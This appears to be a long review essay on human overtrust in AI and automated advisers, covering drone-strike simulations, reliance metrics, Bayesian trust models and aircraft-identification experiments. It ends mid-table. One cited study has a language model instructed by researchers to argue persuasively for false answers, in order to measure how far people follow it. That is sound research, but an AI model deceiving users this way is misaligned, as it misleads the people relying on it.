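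The researchers wanted participants to take the task seriously, so they first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also explained in the instructions that surviving enemies would kill civilians, so refusing to fire was not a safe option either.

In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates worked in a laboratory with either a life-size humanoid robot or a projection of it. The second experiment had 423 participants, recruited online in the United States, and used three robots shown on a screen. One was the same humanoid, and another was a machine with cameras that spoke the same lines. The third looked like that machine but gave its verdicts only in a text box.

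### What the participants did

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First judgments that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Judgments reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Judgments reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Second judgments that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first judgment when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
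| Average first confidence of those who then switched | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| Average first confidence of those who kept their answer despite disagreement | 66.0 | 67.0 |

The large falls in accuracy occurred on trials where the robot disagreed. On the half where it agreed, participants nearly always repeated their first answer, so accuracy over all 12 trials of the first experiment fell less, from 72% to about 63%.

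The robot's advice was random, so its agreement was no evidence that participants were right, but it still raised their confidence by about 16 points in both experiments. When the robot disagreed and participants kept their answer, their confidence fell by 8 to 9 points. Those who switched relied on the robot without being convinced that it was right. In the first experiment they were no more confident in their new answer (48.4) than in their old one, and in the second they were only slightly more confident (54.0).

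The robot's face and body made no difference to how often people switched. In the second experiment, participants reversed their judgment in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the text box. A robot that converses may therefore be slightly more persuasive than a text box. Participants who thought the robot more intelligent switched more often, which suggests that they were responding to its apparent competence and not merely trying to conform.

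The 41.3% accuracy in the second experiment is lower than the other results imply. If participants had reversed 67.3% of their judgments regardless of whether they were right, their final accuracy would have been 45%, made up of the right judgments they kept (65% × 32.7%) and the wrong ones they reversed (35% × 67.3%). To reach 41.3%, they must have reversed about 70% of their right judgments and 62% of their wrong ones. Yet Holbrook and colleagues report that participants in both experiments were less likely to reverse a judgment that was right.

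This calculation assumes that first judgments were equally accurate whether or not the robot later disagreed. If participants reversed indiscriminately, the reported figure would require first judgments to have been right 75% of the time before the robot disagreed and 55% before it agreed. Chance is unlikely to produce such a gap across some 2,500 disagreements. The main article does not explain the discrepancy, so the 41.3% figure warrants caution. The first experiment has no such discrepancy. Indiscriminate reversal would have given 46% there, and the reported 53.8% is consistent with participants reversing about 72% of their wrong judgments and 53% of their right ones.

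### When a participant should switch

When two judges disagree about a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. Let c be the probability that the participant's first judgment is right and r the robot's accuracy, and suppose that their errors are independent. The robot is right and the participant wrong with probability r × (1 − c), and the reverse happens with probability c × (1 − r). After a disagreement, therefore,

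P(robot is right) = r × (1 − c) / (r × (1 − c) + c × (1 − r))

This is above one half exactly when r is greater than c. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a participant should switch whenever they think the robot is likelier to be right than they are. For a participant who is right 72% of the time, the formula gives:

| Robot's accuracy | Probability that the robot is right when it disagrees |
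|---|---|
| 50% | 28% |
| 60% | 37% |
| 72% | 50% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 90% | 78% |

The robot's true accuracy was 50%, so participants should never have switched, but they didn't know its accuracy and had to guess. Someone who thinks any accuracy from 50% to 100% is equally likely should treat the robot as 75% accurate, and should switch whenever their own chance of being right is below 75%, as it was for the average participant.

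Many participants probably started with a higher estimate. The task was to remember which symbol went with which of eight pictures, and a computer with a camera can store eight pictures perfectly. In the second experiment, participants rated how well they and the robot could do this task on a scale from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect"). They gave the robot 3.78 on average, close to "good", and themselves 2.85, just below "fair". Anyone who believed the robot was better at the task was right to switch. But the ratings came after the task, and people may have adjusted them to justify what they had done.

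The confidence ratings also suggest that participants switched for sensible reasons. In the first experiment, those who switched had started with a confidence of about 49, and those who kept their answer had started with about 66. People deferred to the robot when they were less sure of themselves, as the rule recommends. The ratings are not percentage chances of being right, since the average rating was 55 even though 72% of first judgments were right.

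Participants were also less willing to change their answer from "ally" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "ally". Switching to "enemy" on the robot's advice meant killing people they had taken for civilians. If they considered that worse than sparing an enemy, they were right to demand stronger evidence before switching.

### Whether this was overtrust

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways to grade reliance on AI. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the AI was right, and strategy-graded reliance depends on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. Strategy grading is fairer to someone who has to decide before the answer is known. But a researcher who knows that the robot answers at random will have different expectations of it from a participant who has only heard it introduce itself.

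To a researcher who knows the robot's advice was random, the participants clearly relied on it too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* defines a person's reliance level as how often they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. In the drone experiments this is the reversal rate, which was 58% in the first and 67% in the second. Under this framework, people over-rely on the AI if their level is higher than that of a rational decision-maker who knows how both sets of answers relate to the truth. That decision-maker would have ignored the robot's random advice, so the right level was zero.

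The framework measures this loss of accuracy against a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is the accuracy of the human or the AI alone, whichever is higher, and the benchmark is the best accuracy possible by choosing between them case by case. In the first experiment both were 72%, assuming that no first judgment was worse than a coin flip. When the robot disagreed, participants' accuracy was 54%, which is 18 percentage points below the benchmark. They did better than the 46% they would have got by reversing judgments indiscriminately, but random advice could not have raised their accuracy above the baseline, however well they chose which judgments to reverse.

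The label also fits Lee and See's definition, because participants thought the robot was better at the task than they were, although it did no better than chance.

It is much less clear that they reasoned badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that an experiment can attribute poor performance to bias only if it tells participants how their decisions will be scored and gives them the information a rational person would need to find the best decision. Hullman and colleagues found that only 10 of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in human judgment in AI-assisted decisions met this standard in at least one condition.

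The drone simulation doesn't meet it either. Participants could see that the two symbols were equally common, but they weren't told how accurate the robot was or how much worse one mistake was than the other, so they faced ambiguity rather than risk. A participant who expected the robot to be right 90% of the time should have switched in most disagreements, while one who expected 60% should have switched in very few. Participants couldn't tell from the instructions which expectation was correct.

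The robot did say it could make mistakes, but so could the participants, and even a machine that errs once in a thousand images can make mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty, and how often it agreed with them does give some information about its accuracy. The instructions made both kinds of mistake deadly, so a participant who kept a doubtful answer was not being more cautious than one who switched. This counts against the argument that nobody should defer to an untested machine when lives are at stake.

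The experiments therefore show that people given a brief description of an AI may assume it is better than they are, and that this can make their decisions worse. They are weaker evidence that people defer to AI in general. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI's answer differed from people's own, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. The corresponding estimates for the first drone experiment are 72% and 53%. The drone task may have made people unusually ready to switch because it was hard and they had little confidence in their memory. Its designers also acknowledge that it bore no resemblance to real military procedures. Neither sample was selected for military experience, unlike the cadets in a later experiment.

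### Asking people to be sceptical

In *Study* (2024), UC Merced's announcement of the results, Holbrook called for "a healthy skepticism about AI". Scepticism would have helped in the drone simulation, where the advice was random. But if the robot had been right 90% of the time, a participant who ignored it would have stayed at about 72% accuracy instead of reaching 90% by following it.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a sceptical instruction on 131 people in four experiments. Participants either sorted real photographs from AI-generated images or assigned geometric shapes to two types. They worked alone in one session and with advice from a supposed AI in a second. The advice was right about 90% of the time at the start and end of the second session, but its accuracy fell in steps from 75% to 45% in the middle. Everyone heard that the AI was good at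 the task but made some errors. One group also received the sceptical instruction, which said that human intuition was a useful guide to those errors and that they should be cautious and decide for themselves when to use the advice.

The advice increased sensitivity (d′, how well people separate the two categories) by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other. Peters and Scharlau describe this as no overall change, with a small tendency to worsen. Correct advice helped the sceptical group less, raising d′ by 1.4 instead of 1.5. Wrong advice lowered the sceptical group's d′ by 0.64 instead of 0.68, a difference that could be due to chance. Only one of the four experiments showed a benefit from the instruction.

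The instruction came only at the start of the session, and stronger or repeated warnings might have more effect. But a warning to be sceptical does not identify which advice is wrong. It makes sense only if people trust the AI too much, and nobody can establish that without knowing how accurate the AI is. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust (2025)* proposes that AI systems should gauge their users' overtrust and counter it where necessary. To do that, a system would also need a good estimate of its own accuracy on the task.

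### Delaying or withholding advice

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive the AI's advice, or giving advice only on request, so that they are less inclined to accept it uncritically. But their own participants had committed to an answer before the robot gave its advice, and they still reversed most of the answers that the advice disagreed with.

In three experiments on face matching, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, varied when advice appeared. People had to judge whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right about 92.5% of the pairs, but participants knew only that it sometimes made mistakes. The researchers compared advice shown together with the faces to three alternatives:

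| When the advice appeared | How people responded, compared with advice shown from the start |
|---|---|
| A verdict, on request | They followed the AI more when they asked for its advice |
| A similarity rating, on request | They followed the AI less when they asked for the rating |
| A verdict, only if it contradicted the person's first answer | They followed the AI less |

None of the alternatives significantly changed overall accuracy. Delayed and selective advice could reduce over-reliance, but Kokje and colleagues conclude that it also led people to ignore more correct advice. The AI was right about 37 of the 40 pairs in each block, so a general reluctance to follow it can easily do more harm than good, whereas reluctance could only have helped with the robot, whose advice was random. A designer who doesn't know the AI's accuracy therefore can't tell whether delaying its advice will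 improve decisions.

A better way to reduce over-reliance is to give people something they can check. For example, an AI can highlight its proposed path through a maze, which a person can trace much faster than they could solve the maze. Fok and Weld list 29 experimental comparisons in which an AI explained its advice. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the human and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanations mostly described how the AI had reached its answer, and none clearly produced such a gain. In the drone simulation, a saved copy of the photograph with its symbol would have settled every disagreement, whatever the robot's accuracy. Security officers can sometimes check a detector's answer by opening the bag.

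### Combining independent judgments by rule

People who cannot tell good AI advice from bad might do better without seeing it. Berger and colleagues propose a rule in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice, breaks the tie.

Let H be the accuracy of each person and A the accuracy of the AI. If all their errors are independent, the accuracy of the rule is

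H × A + H × (1 − A) × H + (1 − H) × A × H

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the other two, one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. Applying the formula to people who are right 72.1% of the time, like those in the first drone experiment, gives:

| AI's accuracy | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|
| 40% | 68% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 77% | 83% |
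| 90% | 88% |

With a random robot, the rule is exactly as accurate as one person working alone, whereas the actual participants' accuracy fell to about 63% after they heard the robot's advice. The only extra resource needed would have been a second person's time on half of the images. With a good robot, the rule gives most of the available benefit, although always following a robot that is right 90% of the time would be slightly better.

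In all ten datasets, the rule was more accurate than people who received the AI's advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. Berger and colleagues calculated the rule's results from judgments that people had already made without advice, so no organisation had to use it. The rule was right about 10 points more often than advised people when the AI was right, and about 12 points less often when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

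The tie-breakers' errors were also not independent of the AI's. Tie-breakers gave the right answer in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right but only 47% of those where it was wrong. With independent errors, the two figures should have been about the same. Cases that mislead an AI evidently tend to mislead people too, so the formula may be optimistic.

The rule can also fail when people have little skill of their own. It was more accurate than AI advice that came with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three failures came from a task of spotting deceptive hotel reviews, in which unaided people were right just 51% of the time. The rule also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

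People can apply the rule without knowing the AI's accuracy, but choosing it over human judgment alone requires good reason to think that the AI is right more than half the time. A less accurate AI would make decisions worse. The right accuracy measure also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which a majority vote ignores. At the 1% airport, for example, the officer should open any bag that either the officer or the detector flags, but the tie-breaking rule would leave some of those bags closed.

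## Learning whom to trust with and without feedback

An operator who finds out after every case whether the detector was right can learn how accurate it is by counting. One way is to keep two numbers, α for evidence that the detector is right and β for evidence that it is wrong. The operator adds 1 to α after each success and 1 to β after each failure, and sets trust at

trust = α / (α + β)

If both numbers start at 1, trust starts at 50%. With a detector that is right four times in five, it would develop like this:

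| Successes | Failures | Trust | Trust after one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 71.4% | 62.5% |
| 16 | 4 | 77.3% | 73.9% |
| 80 | 20 | 79.4% | 78.6% |

As the record grows, trust approaches the true 80% and a single failure matters less. Bayes' rule gives exactly these figures for someone who initially considers every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely. Someone with a good initial opinion of the machine would start with a higher α, and someone whose opinion is hard to change would start with larger values of both parameters.

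### Three responses to the same feedback

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, fitted a version of this model to data from 130 people who worked with a simulated threat detector. Participants had to keep a drifting circle on target with a joystick while looking for a human figure in photographs from drones. They could see only one display at a time, so checking the photographs lowered their joystick score. At the start of each of 100 trials, a recorded voice announced "Danger" or "Clear". After each trial, participants learned whether there had been a threat and whether the detector had been right, and then rated their trust in it.

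The fitted model lets each person have their own starting values and weigh successes and failures differently. Chung and Yang sorted people by their average trust and by how far their ratings strayed from the model's predictions. They called 91 people Bayesian decision makers because their trust was fairly high and changed smoothly, as the model predicted. Another 25 were disbelievers, whose trust stayed very low, and 14 were oscillators, whose trust swung widely.

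The people labelled "Bayesian" did not necessarily learn the detector's accuracy from the feedback. On average, their α started at 232 and their β at 128. With a detector that was right 66% of the time, 100 trials would add about 146 to α and 64 to β. A person with these average values would start with a trust of 64% and finish at 66%, so their modelled trust ends near the detector's accuracy mainly because it started there. The ratings also ran from no trust to absolute trust, which is not quite the same as a probability of being right.

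A disbeliever with that group's average values would start at 18% and finish at about 15%, because each failure counted 15 times as much as a success. Disbelievers checked the photographs on 78% of trials, compared with about half for the other groups. They were not significantly better at the detection task, which deducted points for slow answers, and they did worse with the joystick. They averaged 963 points in total, compared with 1,082 for the Bayesian decision makers.

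Chung and Yang also trained a program to predict a person's type from seven traits, including neuroticism and expectations of technology. It was right 70% of the time. Guessing that everybody was a Bayesian decision maker would have been just as accurate, since 91 of the 130 people were, but it would have missed every disbeliever and oscillator.

The model has a more serious weakness for threat detection, which Chung and Yang acknowledge: it treats a correct alarm and a correct silence as the same kind of success. They assigned participants to detectors that were right between 62% and 70% of the time. All of these detectors caught 80% of threats and raised false alarms on 40% of harmless trials. Their overall accuracy differed only because threats were more common in some conditions than in others:

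| Detector's overall accuracy | Trials with a threat | "Danger" was right | "Clear" was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 10% | 18% | 96% |
| 66% | 30% | 46% | 88% |
| 70% | 50% | 67% | 75% |

Counting alarms and silences separately would solve this. In the 62% condition, if all the counts start at 1, trust after 100 trials would be 20% for "Danger" and 95% for "Clear". Both figures depend on the base rate, so an operator who moves between sites should instead track the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The hit rate takes a long time to learn where threats are rare. At an airport where one bag in a thousand holds a weapon, an officer who learned the contents of every bag would see only about ten threats in 10,000 bags.

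### Taking the feedback away

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared learning with and without feedback, though not in threat detection. Each participant answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, even a false one.

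In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The first three experiments all used psychology undergraduates:

| Experiment | People | Feedback | Switched after an always-right assistant | Switched after a half-right assistant | Switched after an always-wrong assistant |
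|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | 106 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, conversation | 97 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | 103 | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | 114 | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |

With feedback, people followed the assistant with the better record more often. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Experiment 3 is the stronger test because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times.

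Fewer people switched in experiment 3 because they were surer of their answer to the fifth question. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one on which the participant had little confidence. In the third, it was the one they had answered most confidently and correctly, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The 67% who followed the previously helpful assistant had some reason to, because feedback had shown them that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, while the assistant had been right all four times. If the counts of right and wrong answers each start at 1, the estimated accuracy is 50% for the participant and 83% for the assistant. For an assistant that had been wrong all four times, the estimate is 17%, so the 21% who still followed it had much less reason to.

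People without feedback did notice some bad arguments. Over the first four conversations of experiment 2, the always-right assistant won 83% of its disagreements with participants and the always-wrong one won 53%. The gap was already there in the first conversation, before either assistant had a record. Participants were very confident about these questions and probably knew enough to resist some of the false arguments. But resisting them did not make participants less willing to follow the same assistant on the fifth question, which they knew less about.

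A threat detector's alarm usually comes without an argument, so the one-line hints in experiment 3 are a closer comparison. They stated only which answer was supposedly correct, so people had nothing in the hint itself to judge. Without feedback, people accepted false hints about as often as true ones in the first four questions (32% and 25%).

People trusted the assistants heavily at first, and feedback lowered that trust when the assistants were wrong. In a fourth experiment, 263 people recruited online took advice from either a language model or another person, and everyone received feedback. In the first conversation, participants sided with the language model in 83% of disagreements and with human advisers in 50%. By the fifth, they sided with a language model that had always been right in 90% of disagreements, and with one that had been right half the time in 55%. Operators who start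 with this much trust and never learn the outcomes have no reason to reduce it.

### Agreement as a substitute for the truth

An operator who never learns the truth can still notice how often the detector agrees with their own judgment. Let p be the operator's accuracy and q the detector's, and suppose that each gives one of two answers and that their errors are independent. Both are right with probability pq, and both are wrong, and so give the same answer, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The rate at which they agree is therefore

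A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Solving for the detector's accuracy gives

q = (A − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Participants in the first drone experiment were right about 72% of the time on their own, and the robot agreed with them on half of the trials. The formula gives (0.50 − 0.28) / 0.44, or 50%, which was the robot's true accuracy. So participants could in principle have worked out that the robot was guessing without learning whether a strike had hit an enemy.

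Twelve trials were far too few to estimate the robot's accuracy this way. The standard error of an agreement rate near one half is √(0.25/12), or about 0.14, and dividing by 0.44 raises the standard error of the accuracy estimate to about 0.33. With that much uncertainty, an estimate of 50% is consistent with almost any accuracy. A robot that was right 90% of the time would, on average, agree on about eight of the 12 trials instead of six. Reducing the standard error to 5 percentage points would take more than 500 trials, and participants would also have to know their own accuracy.

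Agreement becomes more informative as the operator's own accuracy rises:

| Operator's accuracy | Agreement with a detector that is right 90% of the time | Agreement with a detector that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% | 50% |
| 72% | 68% | 50% |
| 95% | 86% | 50% |

If the operator is only guessing, they can't learn the detector's accuracy from how often it agrees with them, and the formula divides by zero. Jones and colleagues deliberately created this situation in the first four conversations. Participants had originally been right on half of the questions, and the assistant agreed with them on half, whatever its accuracy. The results without feedback therefore show how people do when agreement can't help them. People who are usually right may do better.

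In the first experiment of *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019), 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which held more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. After each judgment, one of four simulated advisers gave an opinion in a recorded voice, and participants could revise their answer and their confidence in it. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual trials.

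More accurate advisers had more influence in both groups. There was no reliable difference between the groups, but with only 23 people in each, the study could have missed a moderate one. The group without feedback still learned something, despite having little evidence. An accurate adviser would agree with them on about 62% of trials according to the formula, and an inaccurate one on about 54%. Each person met each adviser about 100 times, so the difference was about eight agreements.

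Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people learn more from agreement by taking account of their own confidence. Someone who is sure of an answer can conclude that an adviser who disagrees is probably wrong, while disagreement about a guess means little. In effect, the person uses a different p for each case. The person can also discover that an adviser is the better judge, because a very good adviser will agree on nearly all the cases where the person is rightly confident and disagree on many of the others. Counting agreements as successes can't show this, since even a perfect adviser agrees only as often as the person is right.

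Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people judge AI in a similar way. They asked online workers to predict whether speed daters wanted to see their dates again, with help from a machine-learning model. People tended to feel confident about the first 20 cases, though they were not always right. The model gave the popular answer on 40%, 70% or all of these cases, depending on the group. The workers were not told how accurate the model was. On ten further cases, they relied on the model more if it had agreed with them more on the first 20.

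In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told people between the two phases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of the first 20 cases, without telling them which answers were right. People's reliance on the model then depended mostly on that figure, and how often the model had agreed with them earlier no longer had a clear effect.

In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022), Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. During training, an algorithm agreed with them on nine, five or one of ten difficult cases. The amount of agreement had little effect on how much they relied on the algorithm later. This need not contradict the results above, because people were right on only 45% of the difficult cases, and at that level of accuracy agreement is almost no evidence of how good the algorithm is.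 They were right to ignore it, whether or not they knew why. They had also been told that the algorithm's probability estimates were well calibrated, so they had less need to judge it by agreement.

In that study, outcome feedback reduced reliance among people whose algorithm had rarely agreed with them during training. Their later predictions matched the algorithm's 66% of the time if they had received feedback and 76% if they had not. Such a drop may occur because people have learned that the algorithm is fallible, but it does not show that they have learned which of its predictions to reject.

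### When agreement misleads

The formula fails if the operator and the detector tend to make the same mistakes. In their second experiment, again with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy by controlling when each adviser agreed. One adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time, including on five out of six of the participant's mistakes. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed only 60% of the time. With participants who are right 70% of the time, the formula gives:

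| Adviser | Agreement | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the participant's mistakes | 80% | 60% | 125% |
| Makes different mistakes | 60% | 80% | 75% |

An accuracy of 125% is impossible, so the errors cannot be independent. If they were, even a perfect adviser would agree with the operator only 70% of the time, which is how often the operator is right. If a detector agrees with an operator clearly more often than the operator is right, the two must share mistakes. An operator can apply this test without feedback on each case, but needs to know their own accuracy, and the test would miss a smaller share of common errors.

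Participants without feedback rated advisers who agreed with them as more trustworthy, whether or not those advisers were accurate. Accuracy also affected whose advice they followed, but less than agreement did. Even participants who received feedback gave extra trust to advisers who agreed with them.

In a third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, all the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. One adviser agreed mainly when the participant was confident, as someone with the same biases would. People without feedback rated this adviser highest, significantly above one whose agreement did not depend on their confidence, while people with feedback rated it lowest. Taking one's own confidence into account makes agreement more informative when the adviser's errors are independent of one's own, but it also favours an adviser who shares one's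 most confident mistakes. Lu and Yin warn that people may likewise rely too much on AI models that share their biases and too little on models that could correct them.

Misjudging one's own skill causes a different error. Suppose an operator who is right 72% of the time works with a detector that is right 90% of the time. They will agree on about 68% of cases. If the operator believes their own accuracy is 90%, the formula gives an accuracy of only 72% for the detector. The operator therefore has the two accuracies reversed and will keep their own answer whenever they and the detector disagree. More cases would not correct the mistake, because an operator who really was right 90% of the time would also agree with a 72% accurate detector on about 68% of cases.

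Agreement is even less useful when threats are rare. Suppose 1% of bags at an airport hold a threat, and an officer correctly judges 90% of dangerous bags and 90% of harmless ones. A detector that catches 95% of threats and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless bags would agree with the officer on 86.0% of all bags. A detector that caught no threats but raised false alarms at the same rate would agree on 85.2%. Nearly all the agreement concerns harmless bags, so the officer would need to compare thousands of verdicts to notice the difference.

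People may also treat agreement between verdicts as evidence that they are right when it is not. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were overpriced. An AI system gave an overall verdict on each car, and half of the participants also saw separate verdicts that the same model had reached from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

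| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed: followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agreed: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagreed: followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagreed: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the verdicts agree made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing them disagree changed almost nothing, although the researchers had predicted that the separate verdicts would help most then. The figures for wrong advice come from only eight cars in each category, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

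Overall accuracy on the cars with agreeing verdicts still rose by about 4 percentage points, because the AI was right more often than the participants. With a less accurate system, the same response would have lowered accuracy. Participants had some reason to take agreement seriously, since two independent assessments that reach the same conclusion normally support it. Nobody had told them that the researchers had removed the connection between agreement and correctness. But both assessments came from one model, which could easily make the same mistake twice.

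### Meeting the machine partway

Even when people receive feedback on every trial, they may not use it to fine-tune the weight they give to advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had 89 people estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a moving pattern. Participants then saw a machine's estimate, revised their own and learned the true answer. The researchers measured trust as the share of the distance that people moved towards the machine:

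weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means ignoring the machine and a weight of 1 means adopting its answer. Earlier studies typically found an average of about 0.3, which could mean that people move 30% of the way towards the machine's answer every time, or that they ignore it on 70% of trials and adopt it completely on the rest. Love and colleagues gave each person enough trials to tell such strategies apart. They also asked whether a recommendation far from a person's own answer made people doubt the machine or themselves. Some people did one or the other, but behaviour was best described by an averaging model, in which people move the same share of the way whatever the distance.

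Averaging works well if the person and the machine are about equally good. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight for each is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its typical error. The table compares this with always meeting halfway:

| Person's typical error | Machine's typical error | Error after meeting halfway | Error with the best weights | Best weight for the machine |
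|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 80% |
| 10 | 20 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 20% |

Someone who doesn't know whether their own estimates or the machine's are better may reasonably average the two. But if one's typical error is twice the other's, the average is worse than the better estimate alone. Feedback on both sets of estimates should let people move towards better weights.

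Love and colleagues looked at how people's weights changed with distance, so their results don't show how closely those weights matched the machine's accuracy. An operator also can't average a yes with a no. The nearest equivalent to averaging is to shift the cutoff for calling something a threat by the same amount for every detector, however good it is. An operator who did this would give good detectors too little weight and worthless ones too much, as Meyer and Kuchar found people did in earlier experiments.

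## Aircraft identification by military cadets and the public

Operators who never learn whether a detector was right may still hear how thoroughly it was tested. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave people such a description along with advice, and measured how often they followed the advice. They compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public and concluded that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated. The cadets did follow wrong advice less often, but the description was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice, so it is unclear what their trust was calibrated to.

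### The task

The experiment reuses one from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The 702 members of the public are the people from that survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They began with five untimed practice trials and learned after each one whether they were right. They then saw ten more aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each. On the first five, the features were partly hidden but still gave enough information for a correct answer. The last five were harder, and some had one feature completely hidden.

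After the participant's first answer, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst gave an opinion, and the participant could switch answers. On about one trial in nine, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood. Participants were told that some advisers had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions and that others were "still undergoing testing". The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right or wrong, regardless of how the adviser was described. Both papers mention feedback only for the practice trials.

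### What the percentages count

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials with advice, and the public in 9.0%. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of these trials, and conclude that this error was much more common. The percentages are easy to misread because each is a share of all these trials, and the advice was wrong in only about half of them.

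| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after right advice, share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Did not switch after right advice, share of trials with right advice (approximate) | 89% | 90% |

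The adjusted figures come from the paper's regression, which controls for age, sex, practice accuracy and attitudes to AI. They are about twice the headline rates, but the cadets still made this error less than half as often as the public.

A more serious problem with the 45% figure is that the counts make sense only if they include trials on which the participant had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. Otherwise, participants would have rejected nine in ten pieces of right advice, which is implausible on a task like this. A cadet whose first answer was right 77% of the time, the cadets' average in practice, and who accepted every correction from the AI would never reject right advice. Yet the paper's method would record "algorithm aversion" on about 38% of all that cadet's trials. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from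 other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in one's first answer. Their comparison of the two errors is therefore not evidence that people distrusted the AI more often than they trusted it too much.

The same counts give a rough estimate of how often the AI helped. If its advice was right on half of the trials, cadets switched to a right answer about 29 times and to a wrong one 20 times, while the public switched to a right answer about 78 times and to a wrong one 143 times. The random allocation may not have split the trials exactly in half, so the numbers of switches to a right answer are uncertain by about 20 for the cadets and 40 for the public. The advice still clearly made the public less accurate on these trials, by about 4 percentage points, but it probably made little difference to the cadets.

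### Whether the cadets were better calibrated

The estimate supports part of the paper's claim. Cadets and the public switched about equally often after right advice (roughly 11% and 10% of the time), but cadets switched less often after wrong advice. A general reluctance to listen to the AI would have made cadets switch less often after right advice too. The cadets were evidently better at telling good advice from bad, at least on aircraft they could identify for themselves.

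Kahn and colleagues rest their claim about calibration partly on a different result, the response to the description of the adviser:

| Share of cases in which people switched | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Adviser was an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
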